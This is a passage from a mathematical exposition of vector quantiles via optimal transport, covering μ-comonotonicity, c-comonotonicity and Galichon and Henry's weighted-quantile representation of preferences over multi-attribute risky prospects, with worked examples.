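Proving uniqueness requires a separate geometric argument. For any two distributions μ and ν on d-dimensional space, exactly one gradient of a convex function carries μ to ν, as long as μ gives no mass to sets of dimension d − 1. Every μ with a density satisfies this condition.

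The extension matters for payments with heavy tails. A single payment with quantile function 1/(1 − p) has an infinite mean. With μ uniform on [0,1], ρ_μ is then infinite and many arrangements attain it, so maximising E[XU] no longer identifies the quantile function. But 1/(1 − p) is still the only nondecreasing function that produces the right distribution. McCann's theorem extends this uniqueness to vectors, and *Monge-Kantorovich Depth, Quantiles, Ranks, and Signs* (Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues, 2014) uses it to define vector quantiles without requiring any moments. *Monotone Measure-Preserving Maps in Hilbert Spaces* (González-Sanz, Hallin and Sen, 2023) extends the existence result to infinitely many dimensions, which could represent a payment stream in continuous time.

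### Prospects with finitely many outcomes

For a prospect with outcomes x₁, …, x_K, the convex function is the largest of K functions with constant slopes:

V(u) = max_k (u·x_k − b_k).

The gradient of V is x_k wherever the kth function is largest. The μ-quantile function therefore divides the reference space into K regions, one for each outcome, with straight boundaries. Changing the constants b_k moves the boundaries, and the right constants give each region the same probability under μ as its outcome has under X. Galichon and Henry's guide shows that finding these constants is a convex optimisation problem with K unknowns.

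The table gives the results for the three running examples and for two independent coin tosses, with μ uniform on the unit square.

| Prospect | V(u) | Q_X(u) | ρ_μ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | max(u₁, u₂) | (1,0) if u₁ > u₂, otherwise (0,1) | 2/3 |
| Joint | max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) | (1,1) if u₁ + u₂ > 1, otherwise (0,0) | 2/3 |
| Sure | (u₁ + u₂)/2 | (1/2,1/2) everywhere | 1/2 |
| Independent coin tosses | max(0, u₁ − 1/2) + max(0, u₂ − 1/2) | each attribute pays 1 if its own coordinate is above 1/2 | 3/4 |

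Split's map cuts the square along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), and Joint's map cuts it along the other diagonal. Each half has probability 1/2, as required. We can also check directly that Split's map maximizes the expected scalar product with U. The scalar product of Split and U is either U₁ or U₂, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, whose expected value is 2/3. Split's map attains this bound by pairing (1,0) with the points where U₁ is larger and (0,1) with the rest.

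All four maps are different, so this definition passes the test that attribute-by-attribute quantiles and totals at fixed prices failed. The number ρ_μ alone fails it, because the symmetry of the square gives Split and Joint the same value, 2/3. If μ is instead a normal distribution whose coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, ρ_μ is about 0.40 for Split and 0.69 for Joint, because U₁ and U₂ now tend to be high together.

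A μ-quantile function can also arrange the ten equally likely outcomes (0,9), (1,8), …, (9,0), which the componentwise order cannot rank. For the outcome (k, 9 − k), the scalar product with u is 9u₂ + k(u₁ − u₂), so the best arrangement divides the square into ten parallel bands, with larger values of k where u₁ − u₂ is larger. The outcome (9,0) occupies the corner where u₁ exceeds u₂ by more than about 0.55, and (0,9) occupies the opposite corner. The map therefore orders the outcomes by k, but which end is worse depends on how a decision maker weights the different parts of the square.

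### Normally distributed prospects

If U and X have densities f and g, and V is smooth enough, then V solves the *Monge–Ampère equation*,

f(u) = g(∇V(u)) · det D²V(u),

where D²V is the matrix of second derivatives of V. In one dimension this reduces to f(u) = g(Q(u)) Q′(u), which we can solve by integrating. In several dimensions, closed-form solutions are rare. Normal distributions are the main exception.

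Suppose μ is the standard normal distribution in the plane, and X is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix [[5,3],[3,2]], where the inner brackets are the rows. The two attributes have variances 5 and 2 and a correlation of about 0.95. For any matrix B, the vector BU is normal with covariance matrix BBᵀ. The map u ↦ Bu is the gradient of a convex function only if B is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. So B has to be the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, which is [[2,1],[1,1]]. The μ-quantile function is

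Q_X(u) = (2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + u₂),

and ρ_μ(X) = E[2U₁² + 2U₁U₂ + U₂²] = 3. The expected squared distance between U and X is 7 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 3.

Many other maps produce the same distribution. Simulation programs often use a triangular matrix, which here gives (2.24u₁, 1.34u₁ + 0.45u₂). Conveniently, the first attribute then depends on u₁ alone, but the matrix is not symmetric, and E[X·U] is only about 2.68. The triangular matrix is the product of [[2,1],[1,1]] and a rotation by about 27 degrees. Rotating a standard normal vector gives another standard normal vector, so the distribution of X is unchanged, but the rotation pairs the outcomes with the wrong values of U. Brenier's "polar factorization" generalises this to other prospects. If X has a density, it is the gradient of a convex function applied to a unique rearranged reference vector.

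For the general case, let U have mean m_U and invertible covariance matrix Σ_U, and let X have mean m_X and covariance matrix Σ_X. Galichon and Henry's guide looks for a map of the form m_X + A(u − m_U), where A is symmetric without negative eigenvalues. The covariance matrices match if AΣ_U A = Σ_X. Multiplying both sides on the left and right by the square root of Σ_U gives

(Σ_U^{1/2} A Σ_U^{1/2})² = Σ_U^{1/2} Σ_X Σ_U^{1/2}.

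Taking the square root and solving for A yields the formula

Q_X(u) = m_X + Σ_U^{−1/2} (Σ_U^{1/2} Σ_X Σ_U^{1/2})^{1/2} Σ_U^{−1/2} (u − m_U).

The maximal correlation is ρ_μ(X) = m_X·m_U + tr[(Σ_U^{1/2} Σ_X Σ_U^{1/2})^{1/2}], where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

### Properties that carry over from one dimension

The vector Q_X(U) has the same distribution as X, so the μ-quantile function contains everything a decision maker with law-invariant preferences needs to know. Its values are also possible values of X. Ghosal and Sen (2019) point out in *Multivariate Ranks and Quantiles using Optimal Transport* that most other multivariate quantiles lack this property.

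Q_X also preserves a form of sorting. The condition on pairs implies that v·Q_X(u) never falls as u moves in a straight line in direction v. In particular, raising u₁ alone never lowers the first attribute.

Ghosal and Sen show that if the attributes of X are independent and μ is uniform on the unit cube, the μ-quantile function splits into the ordinary quantile functions of the attributes. The independent coin tosses in the table are an example. The μ-quantile function also splits by attribute whenever X and μ both have independent components, because we can find a convex function V_i for each attribute separately. The sum V₁(u₁) + … + V_d(u_d) is convex, and each component of its gradient depends on only one coordinate.

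### Properties that are lost

When the attributes are not independent, the quantile of one attribute can depend on every coordinate of u. In the normal example, the first attribute is 2u₁ + u₂. Raising u₂ can lower Split's first attribute from 1 to 0 and raise Joint's from 0 to 1. This dependence lets the map distinguish the two prospects, but it also means that a single probability level, such as 10%, no longer determines a dollar amount.

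The map also depends on μ in a more complicated way than in one dimension. For a single payment, a different reference distribution only relabels the probability levels, because a nondecreasing function of a nondecreasing function is nondecreasing. But Chernozhukov and colleagues note that composing two gradients of convex functions does not always give another. Suppose the second coordinate of U in the normal example has standard deviation 2 instead of 1. Halving u₂ and then applying the old map gives (2u₁ + 0.5u₂, u₁ + 0.5u₂). This has the right distribution, but its matrix is not symmetric, so it is not the gradient of a convex function. The new μ-quantile function is approximately (1.70u₁ + 0.73u₂, 0.73u₁ + 0.61u₂).

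For the same reason, the units of measurement matter. If we count the first attribute in cents instead of dollars, the new μ-quantile function is generally not the old one with its first component multiplied by 100. To keep the old arrangement, we also have to divide the first coordinate of U by 100, as we would a price per unit, so that X·U is unchanged.

For single payments, sorting two prospects against the same U makes them as similar as possible, in that Q_X(U) and Q_Y(U) maximise E[XY]. Brenier observed that this fails for vectors. For example, if X is the normal prospect above and Y pays a standard normal amount of the first attribute and none of the second, then the μ-quantile function of Y is (u₁, 0). Sorting both prospects against U gives E[X·Y] = E[(2U₁ + U₂)U₁] = 2. If Y's payment is instead perfectly correlated with X₁, whose standard deviation is √5, E[X·Y] rises to √5 ≈ 2.24.

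## Comonotonicity relative to a reference distribution

Two single payments are comonotonic when both are nondecreasing functions of one uniform variable. Two vector prospects are *μ-comonotonic* when both are μ-quantile maps of one reference vector U with distribution μ. Ekeland, Galichon and Henry introduced this relation and included μ in its name because the relation depends on that distribution. We assume throughout that μ has a density and that all prospects have finite second moments.

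### Definition by additivity

The definition generalises a result that Carlier and colleagues prove for single payments. Let ρ(X) be the largest value of E[XU] over all U with some fixed continuous distribution. Then X and Y are comonotonic exactly when ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y). In the four-state example, with U uniform, ρ is 30 for X, 16.875 for Y and 46.875 for X + Y. Y′ has the same distribution as Y, so ρ(Y′) is also 16.875, but Y′ hedges X, so ρ(X + Y′) is only 38.125.

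Two random vectors X and Y are μ-comonotonic if

ρ_μ(X + Y) = ρ_μ(X) + ρ_μ(Y).

The left-hand side never exceeds the right-hand side. To see why, let U be the vector with distribution μ that maximises E[(X + Y)·U]. Then

ρ_μ(X + Y) = E[X·U] + E[Y·U] ≤ ρ_μ(X) + ρ_μ(Y).

Equality holds only if the same U also maximises E[X·U] and E[Y·U] separately. Brenier's theorem then gives X = Q_X(U) and Y = Q_Y(U). Conversely, if X = Q_X(U) and Y = Q_Y(U) for one U, then E[(X + Y)·U] equals ρ_μ(X) + ρ_μ(Y), so ρ_μ(X + Y) is at least that large. Additivity is therefore equivalent to X and Y having a common U. Galichon and Henry extend the condition to any number of prospects by requiring that ρ_μ of their sum equal the sum of their individual ρ_μ values, which again yields one U for all of them.

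X and Y are μ-comonotonic when the same random vector is nearest to X and to Y, each in expected squared distance, among all random vectors with distribution μ.

For an example, let U be standard normal in the plane and let

X = (2U₁ + U₂, U₁ + U₂) and Y = (U₁, 3U₂).

In matrix form, X = AU with A = [[2,1],[1,1]], and Y = BU with B = [[1,0],[0,3]]. Both matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so both maps are μ-quantile functions. With a standard normal reference, ρ_μ is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is 3 for X and 4 for Y. The sum X + Y = (3U₁ + U₂, U₁ + 4U₂) also has a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and its ρ_μ is 7. Since ρ_μ(X + Y) = ρ_μ(X) + ρ_μ(Y), X and Y are μ-comonotonic.

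Ekeland and colleagues give a test for normal prospects that does not involve U. When the reference distribution μ is standard normal, two normal prospects X and Y with mean zero and invertible covariance matrices are μ-comonotonic if and only if the matrix of covariances E[X_iY_j] equals the square root of X's covariance matrix times the square root of Y's. In the example, this product is AB = [[2,3],[1,3]].

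### Existence, uniqueness and the Split prospect

μ-comonotonicity has all four of the properties that no definition based on the componentwise order could combine. For any two distributions, Q_X(U) and Q_Y(U) form a μ-comonotonic pair. The joint distribution of such a pair is unique, since the quantile functions are. Every prospect is μ-comonotonic with itself. And two μ-comonotonic prospects with the same distribution are equal, because they are the same function of the same U.

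Split and Split′ have the same distribution but are never equal, so by the last property they are not μ-comonotonic for any μ with a density, although they are weakly comonotonic.

For single payments, the joint distribution function of a comonotonic pair is the minimum of their individual distribution functions. For vectors, Fan and Henry (2020) note in *Vector copulas* that this minimum is not even a distribution function, except in very special cases. For comonotonic vectors X and Y, the probability that X lies in a set C and Y in a set D is the μ-probability of the points u with Q_X(u) in C and Q_Y(u) in D.

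If μ is uniform on the unit square, for example, Split's and Joint's maps cut the square along its two diagonals into four triangles, each with probability 1/4. The side of one diagonal that U falls on is therefore independent of the side of the other, so Split and Joint are μ-comonotonic exactly when they are independent. This is possible because Split varies only in the difference between the two attributes and Joint only in their sum, whereas two independent single payments are comonotonic only if one of them is constant.

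### Quantile functions add

If X = ∇V_X(U) and Y = ∇V_Y(U), then

X + Y = ∇(V_X + V_Y)(U).

The sum of two convex functions is convex, and only one gradient of a convex function maps μ to the distribution of X + Y. That gradient is the μ-quantile function of X + Y, so

Q_{X+Y} = Q_X + Q_Y.

Yaari's representation theorem depends on the same equation for single payments, and so does the theory of choice for vectors. The argument also works with positive weights a and b, because aX + bY is the gradient of aV_X + bV_Y at U. All the μ-quantile maps of a fixed U therefore form a convex cone, which contains one prospect for each distribution and is closed under mixing payments.

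In an appendix, Galichon and Henry state the equation for any two prospects, which is too general. Their proof assumes that Q_X(U) + Q_Y(U) has the same distribution as X + Y, which may be false if X and Y are not μ-comonotonic. For example, Split + Split′ pays (1,1) for certain, while the sum of their quantile functions pays (2,0) or (0,2). This error does not affect their theorem, because the independence axiom applies only to μ-comonotonic prospects.

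### When the relation is transitive

Suppose that X and Y are μ-comonotonic, and so are Y and Z. The first pair has a common vector U and the second a common vector U′, so

Y = Q_Y(U) = Q_Y(U′).

If Y has a density, Q_Y has an inverse almost everywhere. Applying the inverse to this equation gives U = U′, so X and Z are quantile maps of the same vector and are μ-comonotonic. This is Galichon and Henry's transitivity result. Fan and Henry call the inverse of the quantile function the *vector rank*. Two prospects with densities are μ-comonotonic if and only if their vector ranks are equal in almost every state. Since equality is transitive, so is μ-comonotonicity among such prospects.

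The result fails when Y is constant. Sure is μ-comonotonic with every prospect, because Q_Sure(u) = (1/2,1/2) for every u and so Sure = Q_Sure(U) for any U. Split and Split′ are therefore both μ-comonotonic with Sure, but they are not μ-comonotonic with each other. The same happens in one dimension, where a constant payment is comonotonic with both X and Y′ in the four-state example.

μ-comonotonicity can fail to be transitive even when the prospect linking the other two is not constant. If μ is uniform on the square and Joint is independent of Split, it is also independent of Split′, which pays in the same states with the attributes exchanged. Joint is then μ-comonotonic with both, although Split and Split′ are not μ-comonotonic with each other. Joint's payment determines only which side of one diagonal U lies on, so the U that Joint shares with Split can differ from the U it shares with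 Split′.

### c-comonotonicity

Puccetti and Scarsini call X and Y c-comonotonic if their joint distribution maximises E[X·Y] for their given marginals, which requires no reference distribution. If X has a density, this means that Y = ∇V(X) for some convex function V.

In the normal example, X and Y are not c-comonotonic. E[X·Y] is the sum of the diagonal entries of AB, which is 5. The formula for normal distributions gives a maximum of √29, or about 5.39. We can also write Y as a function of X:

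Y = (X₁ − X₂, −3X₁ + 6X₂).

The matrix of this map is not symmetric, so the map is not the gradient of any function. The prospect with Y's distribution that does attain the maximum is

W = (1.30X₁ − 1.67X₂, −1.67X₁ + 4.46X₂).

This example also shows that c-comonotonicity is not transitive. If we treat U as a prospect, X and U are c-comonotonic because X is the gradient of a convex function evaluated at U. U and Y are c-comonotonic for the same reason, but X and Y are not. All three have densities, so the condition that makes μ-comonotonicity transitive does not make c-comonotonicity transitive.

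In one dimension, the comonotonic arrangement gives the riskiest total. The table compares the two candidates for that role in the normal example.

| | X + Y (μ-comonotonic) | X + W (c-comonotonic) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first attribute | 10 | 8.97 |
| Variance of the second attribute | 17 | 18.80 |
| Sum of the variances | 27 | 27.77 |
| ρ_μ | 7 | 6.88 |

The c-comonotonic arrangement maximises the sum of the variances, and the μ-comonotonic arrangement maximises ρ_μ. Neither total is a mean-preserving spread of the other, because X + W has a lower variance than X + Y in the first attribute and a higher one in the second. No arrangement is riskiest, because a riskiest one would have the largest possible sum of variances. Only X + W has that sum, and it is not riskier than X + Y. The result reviewed in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, that comonotonic payments maximise every supermodular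 function at once, therefore has no full counterpart for vectors, and a definition has to be based on maximising one chosen criterion.

### How the relation depends on μ

With a single payment, changing μ only relabels the probability levels, so every continuous μ gives the usual notion of comonotonicity.

With two or more attributes, almost every change of μ changes which random vectors are μ-comonotonic. Ekeland and colleagues prove that, for another distribution ν with a density, μ-comonotonicity implies ν-comonotonicity if and only if ν is the distribution of λU + u₀, where U has distribution μ, λ is a positive number and u₀ is a fixed vector.

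1. Let U have distribution μ, and let φ be the convex function whose gradient maps ν to μ, so that U = ∇φ(V) for some V with distribution ν.
2. For any symmetric matrix S with positive eigenvalues, SU is the gradient of a convex function of U. So U and SU are μ-comonotonic.
3. If they are also ν-comonotonic, then SU = ∇ζ(V) for some convex function ζ. Hence S∇φ = ∇ζ, and differentiating gives S D²φ = D²ζ.
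4. The matrix D²ζ is symmetric, because it consists of second derivatives. But the product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. So D²φ(v) commutes with every such S, and only multiples of the identity matrix do.
5. The mixed second derivatives of φ are therefore zero, so its ith partial derivative depends on v_i alone. The diagonal entries of D²φ are all equal, although each depends on a different coordinate, so they must be constant. Hence U is a positive multiple of V plus a constant.

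They trace the difference from the univariate case to the fact that matrix multiplication is commutative only for one-by-one matrices.

In the normal example, let ν be the normal distribution with independent coordinates, mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 2. Then ρ_ν is √17 ≈ 4.12 for X and 7 for Y. These add up to 11.12, but ρ_ν(X + Y) is √122 ≈ 11.05, so X and Y are no longer comonotonic. If we instead double both standard deviations of the original reference distribution, the three values double to 6, 8 and 14, and X and Y remain comonotonic.

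Whether two vectors are comonotonic also depends on the shape of the reference distribution. Fan and Henry use the uniform distribution on the unit cube and point out that a normal vector and its product with the square root of a covariance matrix may then fail to be comonotonic, as U and X do. Under this reference, each coordinate of U's rank depends only on the same coordinate of U, while the rank of X mixes the coordinates. U and Y remain comonotonic because each has independent attributes.

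Shifting or rescaling μ does not change which pairs are comonotonic, so its overall spread does not matter. A normal reference with standard deviation 1 in every direction yields the same comonotonic pairs as one with standard deviation 0.001. But if the spread is zero, so that μ puts all its mass on one point u₀, then ρ_μ(X) = E[X]·u₀. This is additive for all prospects, so every pair counts as comonotonic, even Split and Split′. A reference concentrated on the diagonal line u₁ = u₂ has a similar defect, because ρ_μ then depends only on the total of the two attributes. Requiring μ to have a density excludes both cases. Carlier and colleagues, whose definition roughly amounts to μ-comonotonicity for some unspecified μ, exclude degenerate references by requiring a minimum degree of convexity instead.

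### The case for each notion

If X has a density and we choose its distribution as the reference, the quantile function of X is the identity map, and Y being comonotonic with X means that Y = ∇f(X) for some convex function f. So c-comonotonicity is comonotonicity relative to a reference that changes from pair to pair, which is why it is not transitive.

The main attraction of c-comonotonicity is that we do not have to choose μ. It also matches intuition in some cases where μ-comonotonicity does not. Suppose a second prospect pays the same amount of the first attribute as X in every state and twice as much of the second. Each attribute of one prospect is comonotonic with the same attribute of the other, so the two prospects are c-comonotonic. But they are not μ-comonotonic with the standard normal reference, because their separate values of ρ_μ, 3 and 4.12, add up to 7.12, while ρ_μ of their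 sum is only 7.07.

This is less strange than it looks, because doubling one attribute can change which states are better. If a prospect pays (3,0) in one state and (0,2) in another, the first state is better at equal prices. Doubling the second attribute turns (0,2) into (0,4), which makes the second state better. Someone who trades off the attributes at those prices can therefore use one prospect to hedge the other. But someone who never trades dollars for euros may reasonably see no hedge, and for them μ-comonotonicity is too narrow.

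c-comonotonicity is not free of arbitrary choices either. The product X·Y adds dollars times dollars to euros times euros, so it depends on the units. If we count the first attribute in cents, the map from X to W no longer has a symmetric matrix, and X and W stop being c-comonotonic. μ-comonotonicity survives a change of units as long as we convert the reference vector to match.

C-comonotonicity makes the independence axiom too strong, which is the decisive problem for a theory of choice. Split·Joint equals 1 whenever Joint pays (1,1), whichever attribute Split pays, so E[Split·Joint] is 1/2 under every arrangement and all arrangements are c-comonotonic. Suppose some sure bundle is as good as Split. The bundle is c-comonotonic with everything, so by the axiom, half of Split plus half of Joint must be as good as half of the bundle plus half of Joint, in whatever states Joint pays. The first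 mixture pays (1,1/2) or (0,1/2) if Joint pays together with Split's first attribute, and (1/2,1) or (1/2,0) if Joint pays together with the second. Everyone would have to be indifferent between these two cases, even people who mind risk in euros more than in dollars. With μ uniform on the square, μ-comonotonicity allows only the independent arrangement, so the problem does not arise.

A fixed reference is also useful in statistics. Fan and Henry study how strongly a pair of Asian stock indices depends on a group of three Western ones, apart from the dependence within each group. They convert each group to its vector rank and call the joint distribution of the ranks a *vector copula*. Replacing a group by any vector comonotonic with it leaves the vector copula unchanged, just as increasing transformations leave an ordinary copula unchanged. But c-comonotonic replacements can change it, since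 they do not preserve ranks.

Galichon and Henry add the economic argument that μ-comonotonicity is linked to efficient risk sharing and c-comonotonicity apparently is not. They also distinguish μ-comonotonicity from Schmeidler's comonotonicity, which concerns whether a decision maker likes two prospects best in the same states. The drawback of their approach is that the independence axiom has no definite content until someone specifies μ. Two people who accept the axiom but use references that differ by more than a shift and a rescaling disagree about which prospects can hedge each other.

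## Preferences over vectors as a weighted sum of quantiles

Yaari's theory in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987) extends to vectors almost unchanged once we fix a reference distribution μ. Galichon and Henry (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2012) require independence only for mixtures of μ-comonotonic prospects. They conclude that a decision maker values a prospect by a weighted sum of its μ-quantiles, with separate weights for each attribute. In the examples below, μ is uniform on the unit square unless stated otherwise.

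### The axioms

| | Single payments | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous under weak convergence. | A continuous function on prospects with finite second moments represents the ranking, and it has a non-zero derivative at one prospect at least. |
| Dominance | If Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p, then X is at least as good as Y. | If Q_X(u) ≥ Q_Y(u) in every attribute for almost every u, then X is at least as good as Y. |
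| Independence | If X, Y and Z are pairwise comonotonic and X is at least as good as Y, then αX + (1 − α)Z is at least as good as αY + (1 − α)Z. | The same, for X, Y and Z that are μ-comonotonic. |

In both versions, strict dominance implies strict preference.

*Continuity.* Yaari considered only payments between 0 and 1. For unbounded payments, continuity under weak convergence is too strong a requirement, because even a risk-neutral ranking would violate it. For example, a prospect that pays n dollars with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise converges weakly to zero as n grows, but its mean is always 1. Galichon and Henry therefore measure the distance between two prospects by the expected squared distance between their payments.

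The derivative is the only substantive new requirement because, as Dentcheva and Ruszczyński recall, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking on a connected, separable space always has a continuous numerical representation. A function G has derivative D at the prospect Z if G(Z + H) ≈ G(Z) + E[D·H] for every small change H, with an error that vanishes faster than the size of H. D is a random vector that gives the marginal value of each attribute in each state.

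Galichon and Henry require a derivative at only one prospect because dual preferences have kinks. With the weights φ(u) = (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), for example, adding a small fraction ε of Split to a sure bundle raises its value by ε/3, but giving up the same fraction lowers it by 2ε/3. Only risk-neutral dual preferences have a derivative at sure bundles.

Under the dominance axiom, two prospects with the same distribution rank equal, because they have the same μ-quantile function and so each dominates the other. The axiom therefore implies law invariance, as it does for single payments.

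*Independence.* All three prospects must be μ-quantile maps of one common vector U. In one dimension, pairwise comonotonicity already guarantees a common U.

### The representation theorem

Galichon and Henry prove that preferences satisfy the three axioms if and only if they rank prospects by

γ(X) = E[Q_X(U)·φ(U)],

where U has distribution μ and φ is a function from the reference space to d-dimensional vectors, with E‖φ(U)‖² finite. With two attributes, this is E[Q₁(U)φ₁(U)] + E[Q₂(U)φ₂(U)], where Q₁ and Q₂ are the components of Q_X. The function φ₁ weights the first attribute and φ₂ the second, and both can depend on all the coordinates of u. When d = 1 and μ is uniform on [0,1], φ is the weight function of the univariate theory.

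For a prospect with finitely many outcomes, the weight on each outcome is the total weight of its region of the reference space. With φ(u) = (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), the weights over the half of the square where u₁ > u₂ integrate to 1/6 for the first attribute and 1/3 for the second. Split pays (1,0) there, so this outcome contributes 1/6. By symmetry, (0,1) also contributes 1/6, so γ(Split) = 1/3.

The table compares three choices of φ.

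| Weights φ(u) | Split | Joint | Sure | Independent coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (1 − u₂, 1 − u₁) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Constant weights make the decision maker risk neutral. With the weights in the second row, each attribute counts for less where its own coordinate is high. With those in the third row, each attribute counts for less where the other coordinate is high. This third decision maker prefers Split to Sure and Sure to Joint. All three decision makers would exchange the attributes one for one in sure bundles, yet they rank the risky prospects differently.

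### How the proof works

The functional γ satisfies the independence axiom. The μ-quantile functions of μ-comonotonic prospects add, so γ(αX + (1 − α)Z) = αγ(X) + (1 − α)γ(Z) whenever X and Z are μ-comonotonic. Mixing Z into two prospects that are each μ-comonotonic with it therefore scales both values by α and adds (1 − α)γ(Z) to both, which preserves their ranking.

The other direction starts from a ranking that satisfies the axioms and constructs φ. Slightly rearranged, the argument runs as follows.

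1. Let G be a function that represents the ranking and has a derivative D ≠ 0 at some prospect Z. Write Z = Q_Z(U).
2. Take any two prospects X and Y, and replace them by X̃ = Q_X(U) and Ỹ = Q_Y(U). By law invariance, the replacement does not affect their ranking. X̃, Ỹ and Z are now μ-comonotonic.
3. Suppose X is at least as good as Y. By the independence axiom, εX̃ + (1 − ε)Z is at least as good as εỸ + (1 − ε)Z for every ε between 0 and 1. Hence G(Z + ε(X̃ − Z)) ≥ G(Z + ε(Ỹ − Z)).
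4. For small ε, both prospects are close to Z, where G is almost linear. Subtracting G(Z), dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives E[D·X̃] ≥ E[D·Ỹ].
5. It follows that X is strictly better than Y whenever E[D·X̃] > E[D·Ỹ]. If the two numbers are equal, choose a μ-quantile map M with E[D·M(U)] ≠ 0, say positive. Then X̃ + εM(U) is strictly better than Ỹ for every ε > 0, and by continuity X is at least as good as Y. Adding εM(U) to Ỹ instead shows that Y is at least as good as X. If the number is negative, the same argument works with the preferences reversed.
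6. The ranking is therefore the one given by E[D·Q_X(U)]. Let φ(u) be the expected value of D given U = u. Replacing D by φ(U) does not change any of these expectations, which yields the formula for γ.

Step 3 uses the independence axiom to replace a comparison between two arbitrary prospects with one between prospects in the neighbourhood of Z. The derivative at Z therefore determines the whole ranking. Step 5 requires a suitable map M. Galichon and Henry argue that one must exist, because otherwise D would be zero, contrary to the first axiom.

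The univariate proof by Dentcheva and Ruszczyński uses a separation theorem and needs no derivative. Since μ-quantile functions can also be mixed, a similar proof may be possible for vectors.

The proof that every φ yields preferences satisfying the first axiom has a gap. Galichon and Henry say that γ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the prospect. This can fail when φ is unbounded, because a small change in the outcomes can move the boundary between two regions across points where the weights are arbitrarily large. Even then, γ is continuous, but proving that it has a derivative at some point requires a separate argument.

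### The sign of the weights

The preprint states that φ(U) lies in the negative orthant, so that no weight is positive. This must be a slip. The μ-quantile function of a sure bundle b is constant, so γ(b) = b·E[φ(U)]. Negative weights would therefore rank the bundle (2,2) below (1,1), which is smaller in both components. The error may come from joint work with Ekeland on risk measures, which counts losses as positive numbers, so that larger amounts are worse. We count payments as positive throughout and take the weights to be non-negative.

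Non-negative weights guarantee that γ respects dominance between μ-quantiles, but several different weight functions can represent the same preferences. For example, if μ is the standard normal distribution in the plane, adding the vector (−u₂, u₁) to φ(u) changes γ(X) by E[∇V(U)·(−U₂, U₁)], where ∇V is the μ-quantile function of X. This expectation is the rate at which E[V(U)] changes as we rotate U, which is zero because rotation does not change the distribution of U. The weights (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2 − u₂, 1/2 + u₁) therefore give the same value to every prospect, even though the second pair is negative for some u. Other reference distributions have similar vector fields that are orthogonal to every gradient.

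In one dimension there are no such fields, and preferences determine the weight at each rank up to a common scale. With several attributes, only the values E[φ(U)·M(U)] for gradient maps M matter, so the weight on dollars at a particular point u has no meaning by itself.

### Certainty equivalents

For single payments, γ(X) is the certainty equivalent of X. Galichon and Henry carry over the formula γ(γ(X)) = γ(X), but for vectors it makes no sense, because γ(X) is a number while γ applies to vectors. Their equation γ(aX + b) = aγ(X) + b likewise adds a number to a bundle. The correct version for a > 0 is

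γ(aX + b) = aγ(X) + γ(b), with γ(b) = b·E[φ(U)].

Ekeland and colleagues write the corresponding property of risk measures in this form.

To express the value of a prospect as a sure amount, we have to choose a unit. Whitmeyer measures certainty equivalents along a fixed bundle e, and we can do the same here. If γ(e) > 0, let

c_e(X) = γ(X)/γ(e).

Then γ(c_e(X)e) = γ(X), so X is as good as c_e(X) units of e for certain. All the weights in the table give γ(e) = 1 for e = (1,1), so the values there are already certainty equivalents. With the weights (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), Split is as good as (1/3, 1/3) for certain. If we measure in dollars alone, e = (1,0) and γ(e) = 1/2, so Split is as good as (2/3, 0) for certain. Changing the unit e changes the certainty equivalents but keeps the ranking of payments the same.

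The formula for γ(b) also implies that, under certainty, attributes trade off at fixed rates given by the average weights. This follows from the independence axiom, because sure bundles are all μ-comonotonic with one another. For example, if the attributes are left and right shoes and someone finds (2,0) and (0,2) equally good, then mixing each half-and-half with (0,2) gives (1,1) and (0,2), so this person must consider a pair of shoes no better than two right shoes. The theory therefore treats attributes as imperfect substitutes only when there is risk. The ratio of the weights φ₁(u) and φ₂(u) can vary with u, but under certainty only their averages matter. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant for goods that are not perfect substitutes. Whitmeyer's certainty equivalents are also linear for sure bundles, although his axioms are different.

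### Dominance between μ-quantiles and the usual order

Q_X(U) and Q_Y(U) have the same distributions as X and Y. If Q_X(u) ≥ Q_Y(u) for almost every u, then Q_X(U) pays at least as much of every attribute as Q_Y(U) in almost every state, so X dominates Y in the usual stochastic order. The converse holds for single payments but not for vectors.

For example, let A pay (1,2) or (0,0), and let B pay (1,2) or (0,1), each outcome with probability 1/2. B is A with an extra unit of the second attribute in the bad outcome, so it is better in the usual order. The two μ-quantile functions are:

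- Q_A(u) = (1,2) if u₁ + 2u₂ > 3/2, and (0,0) otherwise.
- Q_B(u) = (1,2) if u₁ + u₂ > 1, and (0,1) otherwise.

At u = (0.2, 0.7), Q_A pays (1,2) and Q_B pays only (0,1), so B does not dominate A in the sense of μ-quantiles, and the dominance axiom does not rank the pair.

Some weight functions rank A above B. With φ(u) = (2 − 2u₁, 0.1), we get γ(A) ≈ 0.517 and γ(B) ≈ 0.483. B's extra unit of the second attribute adds 0.05 to its value, but it also tilts the boundary between the two regions. The first attribute is then received at higher values of u₁ on average, where its weight is lower, and this reduces B's value by 1/12, or about 0.083. This doesn't happen in one dimension, where raising the worse of two payments leaves their ranks unchanged until it exceeds the other.

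Galichon and Henry infer the sign of φ from an axiom weaker than respect for the usual order. Their axiom restricts only the products of φ with gradient maps. Requiring respect for the usual order would rule out a decision maker who turns down a free payment, which is hard to defend. It would also make the proof tidier, because adding a small non-negative H to Z could then never make it worse, so D itself would be non-negative. But the stronger axiom would also exclude some non-negative φ, so the theorem would need a further condition on the weights.

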